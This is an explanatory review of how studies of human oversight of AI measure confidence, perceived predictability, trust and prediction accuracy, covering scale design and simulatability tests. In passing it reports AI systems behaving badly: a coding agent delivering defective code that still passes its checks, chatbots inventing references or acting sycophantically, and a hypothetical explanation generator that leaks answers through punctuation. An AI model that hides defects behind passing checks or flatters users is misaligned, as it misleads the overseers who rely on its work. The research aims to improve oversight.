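# Self-reported confidence, predictive ability and trust in studies of human oversight of AI

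## Confidence, predictive ability and trust as things to measure

Human oversight of AI means people checking, predicting or correcting what an AI system does. Researchers who study it collect both subjective and objective measures. A subjective measure is a person's own report, such as how confident they are or how much they trust the system. An objective measure is a score that compares what the person did or predicted with a reference answer. The two often disagree, and much of the work of designing or reading an oversight study is deciding what each one measures.

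Suppose an overseer chats with a model for ten minutes. She rates her ability to predict the model at 4 before the chat and 6 after it, on a scale from 1 to 7, so her change score (the later rating minus the earlier one) is plus 2. She also takes a short test before and after the chat. Each time, she reads 20 new prompts and picks, from two candidate replies, the one the model will give. She gets 12 right both times, where guessing would yield about 10. These results don't support her rating of 6, but she may have learned something the test was too coarse to detect, since a true gain of five percentage points would add only one right answer.

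Researchers collect ratings like hers. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designing a chatbot character rated how well they could predict its behaviour and how much they trusted it, using seven-point scales before and after the session. Questions answered on a short ordered scale are called Likert items. They can be about quite different things, and the overseer's session contains at least five that studies tend to conflate.

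| Term | Meaning | In the overseer's session |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure a person says she is that one judgement, or a set of judgements, is right | "80% sure", written beside one of her 20 predictions |
| Perceived predictive ability | How well a person feels able to say what a system will do | Her 4 and her 6 |
| Trust | An attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire | Her agreement with "I trust this model" |
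| Prediction accuracy | The share of a system's outputs that a person predicts correctly | 12 out of 20, or 60% |
| Reliance | Behaviour: following or rejecting what a system says | Sending the model's draft to a client unread |

Confidence, predictive ability and trust can vary separately. An overseer might find the model very predictable and distrust it because she can foresee that it will invent references. She might also distrust it but still send the draft because she is running out of time.

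Studies have not always distinguished between confidence, predictive ability and trust. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) separated a user's mental model (their knowledge of how the system works, which a prediction test can probe) from performance. However, they put trust and reliance in one class, which they described mainly as a matter of attitude. Few of the studies they covered had looked at mental models directly, and those few used self-reports or interviews, which could record a feeling of understanding rather than actual understanding. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) still list comprehension scales and prediction tests together as ways to draw out a mental model. They warn that the many methods in use rest on different assumptions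 and give results that are hard to compare. Anyone deciding whether to believe a study of "understanding" or "trust" should therefore look first at what participants were asked or given to do.

### Predicting a model and judging its work

An overseer can be asked to predict what a model will do or to judge whether what it did is right. Researchers often study the first task as simulatability, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, do the second task when they mark individual AI-written sentences as factually correct or not.

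Labelling a text correctly and predicting how a system will label it are different tasks, so the same answer can be right for one and wrong for the other. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, used a simple program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. It handles negation badly and labels "Wasn't good..." as positive. A participant who answers "negative" has understood the review but failed to predict the program, because the correct prediction is "positive" whatever she thinks of the label.

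Someone can be good at judging a model's outputs but bad at predicting them, or the reverse. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose in a model's answer without having predicted the error. A heavy user of the same model may know that it attaches citations to every medical answer but be unable to tell whether they support the claims. Failures of prediction can cause harm before there is any output to judge. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a project's .gitignore (a list of files for version-control software to ignore), and so sends sensitive data to an outside company.

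Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran both tasks with nearly the same material. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI that was right three times in four decided whether fat made up more than a given share of each plate's nutrients. One group of 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In a second experiment, people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

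The form of the explanation made no difference in the prediction task, where accuracy was 64% with either. In the decision task, when the AI was wrong, people still gave the right answer 63% of the time with the example plates and 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. A researcher who had run only the prediction task would have seen no reason to prefer either form, which shows that an objective score can mislead when it comes from the wrong task. Trust ratings would also have misled the researcher, because people in the decision task trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), even though they caught fewer of its errors. Different people did the two tasks, so the experiment compares explanations and doesn't measure how often people who predict the AI well are poor at judging its answers.

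### Calibration and discrimination

The percentages people attach to their judgements can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every evening has good calibration if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%, on about 20% of the days for which she said 20%, and so on. She has good discrimination if she gives higher chances to days that turn out wet than to days that turn out dry.

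A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating between wet and dry days, and vice versa. Suppose it rains three days in ten. A forecaster who says "30%" every evening is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A colleague who says 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one discriminates perfectly, and her listeners will soon learn to take an umbrella only when she says 90%. But she is badly calibrated, since it never rains on the days she says 60%.

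An overseer's confidence is the probability she gives to her own judgement being right. If she writes "90% sure" beside all 20 predictions and gets 12 right, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Her confidence also doesn't help her find the eight mistakes, because it is the same for every prediction. To show which answers deserve a second look, it would need discrimination, meaning that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examine both overconfidence and discrimination in people who estimate the chance that a language model's answer is correct. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to put that chance too high.

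Her rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of right predictions, so no accuracy score could show that it is too high by some number of points. Researchers can test whether people who give a 6 predict better than people who give a 4, and whether ratings and scores rise together, but they cannot identify overconfidence by comparing a rating directly with an accuracy score.

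### Why studies ask people at all

One reason is that a rating takes seconds to collect, while a prediction test needs new prompts, a record of how the model responds to them, and someone to score the predictions.

A better reason is that how people feel about a system may determine whether they check it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described examining a system's work at first and becoming less careful once it seemed reliable. One became cautious again only when an AI cited an article that did not exist. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 people asked a model questions about videos over 392 trials. For each unit by which a person's trust after a response exceeded their own average, the odds that they intended to delegate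 more were about fifteen times higher. This link is very strong, but the intention to delegate is also self-reported, and participants stated it at the same step as their trust, so part of the link may come from people keeping their two answers consistent.

By contrast, *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, found no detectable association between trust and checking the chatbot's output, and only a weak one between trust and stepping in to steer it. Some people seem to check routinely, however much they trust the chatbot. Both results rely on self-reported behavior. The safest reading is that trust ratings may predict reliance in some settings, but that this has to be tested in each new one.

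The third reason to measure confidence is false assurance, which is probably the most important for safety. An overseer who is wrong but feels sure has no prompt to ask for help or look again, and the people who depend on her will take her approval at face value. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes defective code that passed them. Participants missed these silent defects in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

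Some figures that seem to show the same thing are weaker evidence. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 80.0% of participants were confident that they could prove a solution correct, on a problem where only 47.8% of answers were correct. The gap is large, but 80.0% is the share of participants who were confident, not an average of stated probabilities, and the two percentages do not show whether the confident participants were the ones who answered incorrectly. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied an AI assistant for literature reviews. After a short session, 22 of its 63 users gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 for trusting the summaries without further checking. These ratings cannot show whether that trust was misplaced, because that depends on how good the summaries were.

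### Felt and actual learning

Schuff and colleagues argue against relying on test scores alone, even though self-reports can be this inaccurate. Their main example comes from physics teaching. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to two classrooms. For one class meeting, students in one room heard a polished lecture while those in the other worked through the same problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the next meeting. Slides and handouts were identical. After each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

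Among 149 students, those in active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than those in lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest three reasons: a fluent lecture feels like learning, beginners are poor judges of what they know, and students unused to active classes took the struggle as a sign that the method was failing. This account fits interviews with 17 of the students, 15 of whom found the active classes disjointed.

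Test scores alone would have shown which method taught more, but not that students believed the better method was worse. That belief can reduce students' effort and lead teachers to abandon the method. An instructor who knew of the mismatch opened a later course with a 20-minute talk on why effort can feel like failure, and over 65% of the students reported at the end of term that their view of active learning had improved. That course had no comparison group, so the talk's own effect is uncertain.

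Felt and actual learning sometimes rise together. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar crossover trial with 146 medical students, in which interactive sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and felt learning by 0.56. These students had already taken team-based classes in their first year, which may be why the effort did not discourage them. Because the relationship between felt and actual learning varies, no standard correction can convert one into the other, and a study has to measure both.

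Schuff and colleagues found a similarly weak link between self-ratings and performance when they studied prediction instead of learning. They built a six-item scale for perceived predictability, a user's own sense of being able to foresee what a system will do. In their experiment with the review-labelling program, 200 people saw 20 example decisions, predicted the program's labels for new sentences and then filled in the scale. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only 0.05. Highlighting the important words with a heatmap produced higher ratings than showing the same information as a bar chart, but did not improve accuracy. Adding randomness to the program reduced accuracy with no detectable fall in the ratings, though each of the noisier conditions had only 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest fall. Higher ratings were associated with somewhat better predictions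 in a statistical model that also accounted for trust, time spent and several other variables. This association is a reason to keep studying such ratings, but it is a weak basis for certifying an individual overseer.

### Four decisions

To find out what the ten-minute chat did for the overseer, researchers have to decide what to ask and what to test, preferably before the chat takes place. "How well can you predict this model?" and "How sure are you of this answer?" are different questions, and neither is about trust. To design the test, researchers have to decide whether the overseer's real job is prediction or judgement. They also have to set a reference score, the value they will treat as the truth about the model's behaviour when they mark her predictions.

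The timing of a confidence rating also affects what it measures. A rating given before the chat may be little more than a guess about an unfamiliar system, and one given after the test may reflect how hard the test felt. If confidence and test scores are both percentages, researchers can subtract one from the other. If confidence is instead a rating that rises from 4 to 6 while the test score stays at 12 out of 20, they have to compare the two across many people, ideally including some who never had the chat.

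## Wording the questions and choosing the rating scale

The overseer's ratings of 4 and 6 answered one general question about the model. Researchers could instead have asked how sure she was of each of her 20 predictions, how many she expected to get right, or where she would rank among other people taking the same test. The answer to each question has to be compared with a different score, and a person can look overconfident on one question and accurate on another.

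### Each judgement or the whole session

Suppose an overseer makes 20 predictions and gets 12 right. If she states her confidence after each one, researchers can check whether she was more confident in her correct predictions than in her wrong ones. A single question about the whole session can show that she overestimated her score, but not whether she knew which predictions were wrong, because she could correctly expect to get 12 right without knowing which 12.

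Repeated questions lengthen a session and can affect the other answers people give at the same time. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed people 18 short videos and asked after each one whether it was AI-generated, how certain they were and how likely they would be to share it. They caution that asking people to judge a video's origin may have made that judgement affect their sharing answers more than it would in everyday viewing. In an oversight study, a confidence question after every answer might prompt people to look again, and the study would then overstate how carefully they work when they aren't asked about their confidence.

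### Number correct, rank or certainty

Xue and colleagues measured three forms of confidence in the same 973 American adults. Before watching the videos, participants estimated how many of the 18 they would identify correctly and how they would rank among 100 American adults at spotting AI-generated videos. During the task, they rated their certainty in each judgement from 0% to 100%. Psychologists call the corresponding errors overestimation (expecting a better score than one gets), overplacement (ranking oneself too high) and overprecision (being too certain of particular judgements).

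| Question | Everyone: stated / actual | Least accurate quarter | Most accurate quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number correct, as a percentage | 61.9% / 62.5% | 59% / 45% | 64% / 82% |
| Rank among 100 people | 62.8 / 50.0 | 59 / 13 | 67 / 90 |
| Certainty, averaged over 18 videos | 63.7% / 62.5% | 62% / 45% | 67% / 82% |

A researcher who asked only about rank would have reported that people overrate themselves by 13 places, while one who asked only for the number correct would have found almost no error on average. The average error was small because the least accurate quarter expected to get far too many right and the most accurate quarter expected too few, and these errors largely cancelled out. Some of this pattern is luck. A person whose true accuracy is 62% will get 9 or fewer of 18 videos right about one time in five, so the bottom quarter includes people whose expectations were reasonable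 but who were unlucky. Even so, the spreads that Xue and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about 0.13 between the expected and actual numbers correct.

The rank question is the hardest of the three to mark. It asked about American adults in general, but the actual ranks came from the study's participants, who had signed up to an online research platform. If such people are better than the public at spotting AI-generated videos, part of the 13-place gap is not an error. Estimates of rank also depend on beliefs about other people, so the overseer might correctly expect to get 12 answers right and still misjudge their rank because they are wrong about how many everyone else will get.

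When Xue and colleagues put all three errors into one statistical model, only excess certainty was still associated with a stronger intention to share the videos, although another of the errors was larger on average. An increase of one standard deviation in excess certainty was associated with a 0.33-point increase on the seven-point sharing question. Excess certainty was associated with a stronger intention to share videos that participants thought were human-made, and a weaker intention to share those they thought were AI-generated. Participants reported their certainty and sharing intention on the same trial but made the other two estimates before the task began, which may partly explain why excess certainty was more closely linked to sharing.

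Asking overseers how certain they are of each answer is most useful when they must decide which answers to recheck. Asking how many answers they expect to have gotten right is better for deciding whether a whole batch of their work needs a second reader. Asking how they rank against other people has a narrower use, perhaps in finding out whether people would volunteer for a job that others do better.

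### Percentages or a seven-point scale

A certainty rating given as a percentage can be compared with accuracy only if people read it as a probability. In a choice between two options, a guess has a 50% chance of being right, and anyone who thinks their chance is lower should switch answers. But the certainty scale in the video study ran from 0% to 100%, and one participant's certainty averaged 1%. That person presumably used 0% to mean "I'm guessing". If many people did the same, the close match between average certainty and average accuracy is partly a coincidence. Researchers can avoid the problem by starting the scale at 50%, or by stating beside it that 50% means a guess.

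A Likert rating has no such built-in meaning, so researchers must assume a conversion before they can score it for calibration. Suppose the overseer's 4 out of 7 had been her confidence in her predictions, of which 60% were right. Researchers might spread the seven points evenly from 0% to 100%, using 100 × (rating − 1) / 6. Her 4 becomes 50%, which makes her underconfident by 10 percentage points. But the test offers two options, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right, and researchers could just as reasonably let 1 stand for a guess and spread the points from 50% to 100%. The same 4 then becomes 75%, which makes her overconfident by 15 points.

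It is better to print the meaning of each rating on the scale, for example "6: I expect to be right nine times in ten", which turns it into a probability scale with seven options. Researchers could instead use the data to convert ratings to probabilities, treating a 6 as 70% if people who choose 6 are right 70% of the time. But this makes the group perfectly calibrated by construction, so researchers can't tell if everyone is overconfident.

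A seven-point Likert rating after each judgement can still show whether people are more confident when they are right, because this property, called discrimination, depends only on the order of the ratings. Likert items also suit feelings that people can't naturally express as a percentage, such as a general sense of being able to follow what a system is doing.

### One question or several

Many studies mix single questions with longer questionnaires. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used six items to measure how understood and validated people felt by a chatbot, but a single item for how objective its responses seemed "in this conversation". Including that phrase is good practice because people then know exactly what to rate.

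Schuff and colleagues object to single items made up for one study. Their example is a slider from 1 to 100 on which people rated how well they could predict a mathematical function. The answer depends on how predictable the function feels but also on how the question happens to be worded, and researchers can't separate the two with one item. With several items, they can check how far the answers agree. The objection is weaker for confidence in a particular judgement, because people are rating something concrete and answer the same question many times. Using several items each time would also take longer, since six items after each of 18 videos would have meant 108 questions.

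The Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale (SIPA) is a tested questionnaire. *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as measuring how far users feel that a system enables them to perceive, understand and predict its information processing. The number of items varies between studies. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people answered six items about a robot head and gave one eye display an average of 4.9 and a plainer one 3.4. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used nine items, with samples that included students playing a card game with an AI partner and users of a chatbot. Readers comparing SIPA scores across studies should first check the number of items and the range of the answers.

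Only two items in the six-item version concern prediction, so a study of whether people feel able to predict a system's behaviour may need a narrower measure.

### The perceived system predictability scale

Schuff and colleagues built their scale for this purpose. They first asked 20 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict an AI system. Their answers suggested that the feeling has separate sources, which the researchers grouped into three facets using the theory of uncertainty.

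Epistemic predictability is the sense of having seen enough of the system. Aleatory predictability is the sense that the system behaves consistently rather than at random. A person who knows everything about a die still can't predict the next roll, so epistemic predictability can be high while aleatory predictability is low. Effective predictability is the overall sense of being able to tell what the system will do.

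Schuff and colleagues then wrote 60 candidate statements. After six researchers judged these for relevance and clarity, they removed 21, reworded five and added one, leaving 40. Next, 20 crowdworkers answered the statements, put each into their own words and explained how they had chosen their answers. That round and some merging left 16 statements, and interviews with five more people cut these to 12. Schuff and colleagues chose the final six using ratings from 200 people, dropping statements that nearly duplicated others or separated high and low raters less well. People answer each statement on a seven-point scale of agreement, and their score is the average.

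| Facet | Statement, in paraphrase | One person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The system's behaviour is predictable | 4 |
| Effective | I can tell what responses it will probably give | 5 |
| Epistemic | I have seen enough responses to predict its behaviour | 3 |
| Epistemic | Its past responses tell me what it will probably say | 3 |
| Aleatory | I can tell why it makes its decisions | 6 |
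| Aleatory | Its behaviour follows a consistent pattern | 5 |

Schuff and colleagues' example ratings add up to 26, so the overall score is 26 / 6, or 4.3. The facet scores are 4.5 (effective), 3.0 (epistemic) and 5.5 (aleatory). This person finds the system orderly but feels she has not seen enough of it, so more examples might help her. The statement about knowing why the system makes its decisions fits its facet loosely, because it seems to be more about understanding than randomness.

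The final items were chosen using ratings from 200 people. Each person saw one of five versions of an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the program was. Participants predicted the program's output for three shapes and then rated the 12 statements. No shape obviously belonged to either class, so participants could not rely on common sense.

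Answers to the final six items agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.80 between pairs. The usual summary of such agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as items agree more and as their number grows. For k items with an average correlation r, it is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which here gives 0.96. If the items are treated as interchangeable, a single one would have a reliability of about 0.80, so asking all six added fairly little reliability. In the second study, alpha was 0.87, which implies a reliability of only about 0.54 for a single item, so the value of extra items depends on the setting. Even a high alpha shows only that people answer the items alike, and it could be just as high if their answers all reflected the same mistaken belief.

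Schuff and colleagues also ran a known-groups test, which checks whether scores differ between groups that ought to differ. Average scores were 2.0 points higher for the most predictable version than for the most random one, and the version people saw accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores. Scores differed detectably between the two versions in six of the ten pairs. In the comparisons that changed only one source of predictability, doubling the number of examples raised scores by 0.5 points and making the program less consistent lowered them by 0.8, but neither difference was statistically significant.

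This supports the overall score more than the facets. Facet scores correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.90, and all three showed the same pattern across the five versions. Schuff and colleagues accept that the evidence favours a single average, but keep the facets for cases where theory predicts that they will differ, such as when people have long experience with an erratic system. No one has yet shown in any sample that the facets differ in such cases.

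### Ratings and accuracy in the second study

For the review-labelling experiment, Schuff and colleagues assigned another 200 people to eight groups of 25. Six groups saw the ordinary program's decisions with a heatmap, a bar chart or no explanation, and either saw only fixed examples or could also try their own sentences in an interface. The other two groups saw noisy versions of the program that randomly changed each word's score. Two sentences appeared twice among the examples so that participants could notice inconsistent answers. The ordinary program mislabels half of the 20 new sentences in the prediction test, so a participant who ignored the program and judged every sentence correctly would score 50%.

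With 200 people, the correlation of 0.05 between ratings and accuracy is compatible with true values from about −0.09 to 0.19, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

Noise had a detectable effect only on accuracy, which fell by roughly 15 percentage points, based on the statistical model's coefficients. Explanation format had a detectable effect only on the ratings, which were about 0.3 points higher with heatmaps than with bar charts. This difference appeared among people who saw only fixed examples. Among those who had typed in their own sentences, ratings were about the same for both formats, based on the coefficients.

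Both findings about ratings come from a model that also held SIPA and trust scores fixed. SIPA scores correlated with predictability ratings at 0.86, so if noise made people feel less able to follow the program, both should have fallen together. Comparing people with equal SIPA scores would then hide most of the fall in predictability ratings. It is therefore safer to conclude only that noise did not lower predictability ratings beyond any effect it had on SIPA.

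Schuff and colleagues suggest that people missed the noise because they already had opinions about restaurant reviews. People who understand a review may feel they also know what the program will do with it, whereas with coloured shapes they have to notice what they don't know. This would explain why the scale picked up differences in predictability with the shapes but not with the reviews. The possibility is worrying for oversight of language models, whose output is nearly always about something familiar.

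### How the ratings could still predict accuracy

Schuff and colleagues found a positive link between ratings and accuracy in a statistical model that controlled for trust, SIPA scores, noise and several other variables. In the same model, higher trust was associated with worse accuracy.

The raw correlation can be near zero despite this positive link if people give high ratings for different reasons. Some have worked out the program's quirks, while others think well of the program in general and haven't looked hard at its mistakes. When the two groups are pooled, their effects on the correlation cancel out. People with equal trust differ less in their general opinion of the program, so more of the remaining variation in their ratings reflects what they have worked out.

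The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear regression with two standardised predictors. The weight on the predictability rating is

(r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ is the correlation of predictability ratings with accuracy, r₂ is that of trust with accuracy, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two ratings. Schuff and colleagues found 0.05 for r₁ and 0.56 for r₁₂. Suppose, purely for illustration, that r₂ is −0.20. The weight is then (0.05 + 0.20 × 0.56) / (1 − 0.56²), or about 0.24, nearly five times the raw correlation. Noise may have contributed too, because a quarter of the participants scored lower for a reason that had little to do with their ratings, and the model allows for that.

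This is weaker evidence than a raw association would be. Predictability ratings by themselves barely distinguish good predictors from poor ones, so an organisation that collected only those ratings could not use them to identify its better predictors. The result also depends on which other variables the analysts include. Predictability ratings share nearly three quarters of their variation with SIPA scores, so when SIPA is held fixed, the link is estimated from only the remaining quarter.

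Schuff and colleagues stress that ratings predicted accuracy (p = 0.01) while accuracy did not detectably predict ratings (p = 0.14). But the two models contain the same variables, with ratings and accuracy swapped as predictor and outcome, and in an ordinary linear regression the two tests would give identical p-values. The difference must come from the curved relationships that these models allow, so the finding needs repeating with new participants before anyone relies on it.

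### Wording faults

A common fault is to leave unclear what participants are predicting. In *Neural Transparency*, participants wrote a system prompt (the instructions that set a chatbot's character) and then answered "How well could you predict unintended behaviors from your system prompt?" One person might take "unintended behaviors" to mean rudeness and another invented facts. The question is also slightly paradoxical, because someone who foresees an unwanted behaviour will probably edit the prompt to prevent it.

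The prediction test in the same study covered eight named traits, including empathy, formality and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of honesty). A participant might predict the chatbot's tone on all eight and still reasonably doubt that she could predict everything else it might do. Her modest rating and good score would then look like underconfidence, although the two measure different things.

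A question can also leave unclear which period participants should rate. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people chatted with a model whose traits could shift and then rated the level of each trait, but the instruction did not specify whether to judge its behaviour at the end or across the whole chat. On a scale from −1 to 1, one participant's ratings were off by 0.83 compared with the average for the chat, but by only 0.50 compared with the model's starting point. The participant may have misjudged the chat or may have interpreted the question differently.

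Sometimes the ratings before and after an interaction are about different things. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) measured 60 people's trust in AI generally before they used a chatbot, then compared it with their trust in that chatbot afterwards. The second average was 0.28 points higher. Using the chatbot may have raised trust, but people may also trust a specific, harmless-looking product more than "AI" in general, even before they use the product.

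A preface to a question can push people towards an answer. The trust question in *Neural Transparency* began "Given that models can be sycophantic or honest" and then asked whether participants trusted the model they were about to use. This preface gives people who had never thought about flattery a reason for doubt, but it may reassure others who take the warning as a sign that the researchers are careful. If the background matters, researchers can give it to everyone on an earlier page and keep the question neutral.

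Some statements contain two questions. Schuff and colleagues' original pool included "I feel a sense of order and direction", which has no good answer for a person who feels order but no direction. The final scale still includes a statement with this problem, that one has seen enough responses to predict the system. Agreeing with it means agreeing both that one can predict the system and that watching it was enough, so a person who can predict it because she has read the manual may not know what to choose.

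Unlabelled scale points cause a problem that is harder to notice. In the interviews, some people described their opinion as neutral but picked 5 on a scale whose middle was 4. If people interpret unlabelled points differently, an average of 5 might mean mild agreement or none. Schuff and colleagues responded by labelling every point, from "strongly disagree" through "neither agree nor disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers can find such problems with little effort by asking a few people to restate each question and explain their answer, as Schuff and colleagues did with 25 people.

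Most of these faults disappear when the question describes the test. Researchers could tell the overseer that she will read 20 new prompts and choose between two replies to each, and that guessing would get about 10 right. They could then ask how many she expects to get right, rather than how well she can predict the model. If she answers 17, they can compare that directly with her actual score of 12.

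## Testing whether people can predict the model

The overseer's 20-prompt test is a simulation test, because she has to work out in her head what the model would do. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For a model that screens loan applications, a forward question would be whether it will approve a given applicant. A counterfactual question would be whether it would still refuse an applicant if their income were $10,000 higher.

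Researchers mostly use these tests to find out whether an explanation helps people predict a model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a procedure that later studies still follow. Their forward test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's prediction.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
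3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations of the model's predictions.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The counterfactual test has only two rounds. In both, participants see 16 or 32 inputs, each with its correct label and the model's prediction. They also see an edited version of each input and must predict the model's output for it. In the second round, they are also given explanations of the original predictions. In either test, the effect of the explanations is accuracy in the second round minus accuracy in the first.

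### Four design rules

| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Explain some items and test people on others | People read the answer off the explanation |
| Measure accuracy without explanations first | Researchers credit the explanations with what people could already predict |
| Balance the items by whether the model was right | People score well by giving the correct answer |
| Require a prediction every time | People answer only the easy items, and a narrow explanation looks better than it is |

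Three earlier studies had tested people on the same items that the explanations covered. This is a serious fault with a method such as LIME, which lists the features that weighed most in a prediction but also displays the predicted probability, and so reveals the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a program trained to produce helpful explanations could learn to write a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one. Anyone who noticed the pattern would predict the model's output perfectly without learning how the model decides.

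Counterfactual tests avoid the crudest form of this leak, because the explanation is about the original input. When forward tests show explanations of the tested items, the leak is hard to remove. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that a language model can work out the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another. To correct for this, it computes the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averages the two gains with equal weight. If 90 leaking explanations raise accuracy by 30 points and 10 non-leaking ones don't raise it at all, the plain average is 27 points and the adjusted one is 15. *Evaluating Explanations* objects that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem, and in this example the whole adjusted gain still comes from explanations that leak.

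The fourth rule is more open to dispute, since "I can't tell" is sometimes the right answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls an input unsimulatable if a person can't infer the model's output from the explanation. It scores explanations on how far they generalise to other inputs and how often people's predictions from them are right. An explanation such as "the model rates reviews containing 'bittersweet' as positive" might be right nearly every time but apply to very few reviews. If people could skip the other reviews, the explanation would look excellent. Researchers can let people answer "I can't tell" in a separate question and still require a guess.

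### Answering the question for oneself

The third rule deals with a fault that can make a simulation score almost meaningless. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A participant ignores the model and answers the questions herself. She gets 90% right, both on the questions the model got right and on those it got wrong. Her answers match the model's on 72 of the 80 questions it got right and on the 2 of the other 20 that she also gets wrong. Her simulation score is therefore 74%, even though she knows nothing about the model.

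| 100 questions | Matches where the model was right | Matches where it was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on 80 | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% |
| Balanced | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |
| Balanced, with shared mistakes | 48 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 68% |

Suppose a participant answers two-choice questions correctly with probability *p* and the model does so with probability *a*, independently of her. Her answer matches the model's with probability *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). If the items are balanced so that the model is right on half of them, this probability is one half whatever her accuracy, so knowing the answers no longer helps her match the model.

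Balancing works less well if she and the model find the same questions hard. In the last row of the table, she gets 96% right where the model was right but only 60% where it was wrong, and she scores 68% on a balanced test without knowing anything about the model. Reporting the two halves separately shows the problem, because she matches 96% of the model's correct answers but only 40% of its errors. Researchers can also collect people's own answers and check whether their predictions match the model more often than those answers do. A balanced score also doesn't estimate how often someone would predict the model correctly in ordinary use, where most of its answers may be right.

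Another approach is to choose a task that people do badly. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used two models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get this right about 60% of the time, while the better model, the language model BERT, was right for 89.8% of reviews. The 173 participants could edit reviews and watch the model's output change, and a test item followed every two training items so that they had less to remember. None of the explanations detectably improved their predictions. The groups predicted BERT's output correctly 56% to 61% of the time. By the formula above, people who judged the reviews themselves would have matched BERT about 58% of the time.

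Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence. One group had trained with highlighted words and a list of 40 informative words, both taken from a simpler model that imitated BERT. At test, without this help, their edits lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, against 9.2 for people who had never seen an explanation. But they were no better at predicting BERT's output (55.7% against 57.1%). They had evidently learned which words mattered but not how to combine them to predict the output. The overseer who scored 12 out of 20 could also have partial knowledge that the score doesn't show.

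### Hase and Bansal's 32 students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were right 81% and 83% of the time, so the study needed to balance the examples between correct and incorrect predictions. Otherwise, participants could have predicted most of the models' outputs just by working out the right answer.

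Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed weighted features, and Anchor gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the prediction. The prototype method showed the most similar known case, the decision boundary method showed a series of edits that would flip the prediction, and a composite combined all four. Ten students took a second test with different data and a different method. After excluding two people who failed a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

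Before seeing any explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs for reviews and 70.7% for census records. Two gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.3 percentage points (95% margin of error ±8.8), and the prototype method raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±8.6). Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so about one would probably have reached significance by chance even if no explanation helped. Most margins were between 8 and 12 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of five points.

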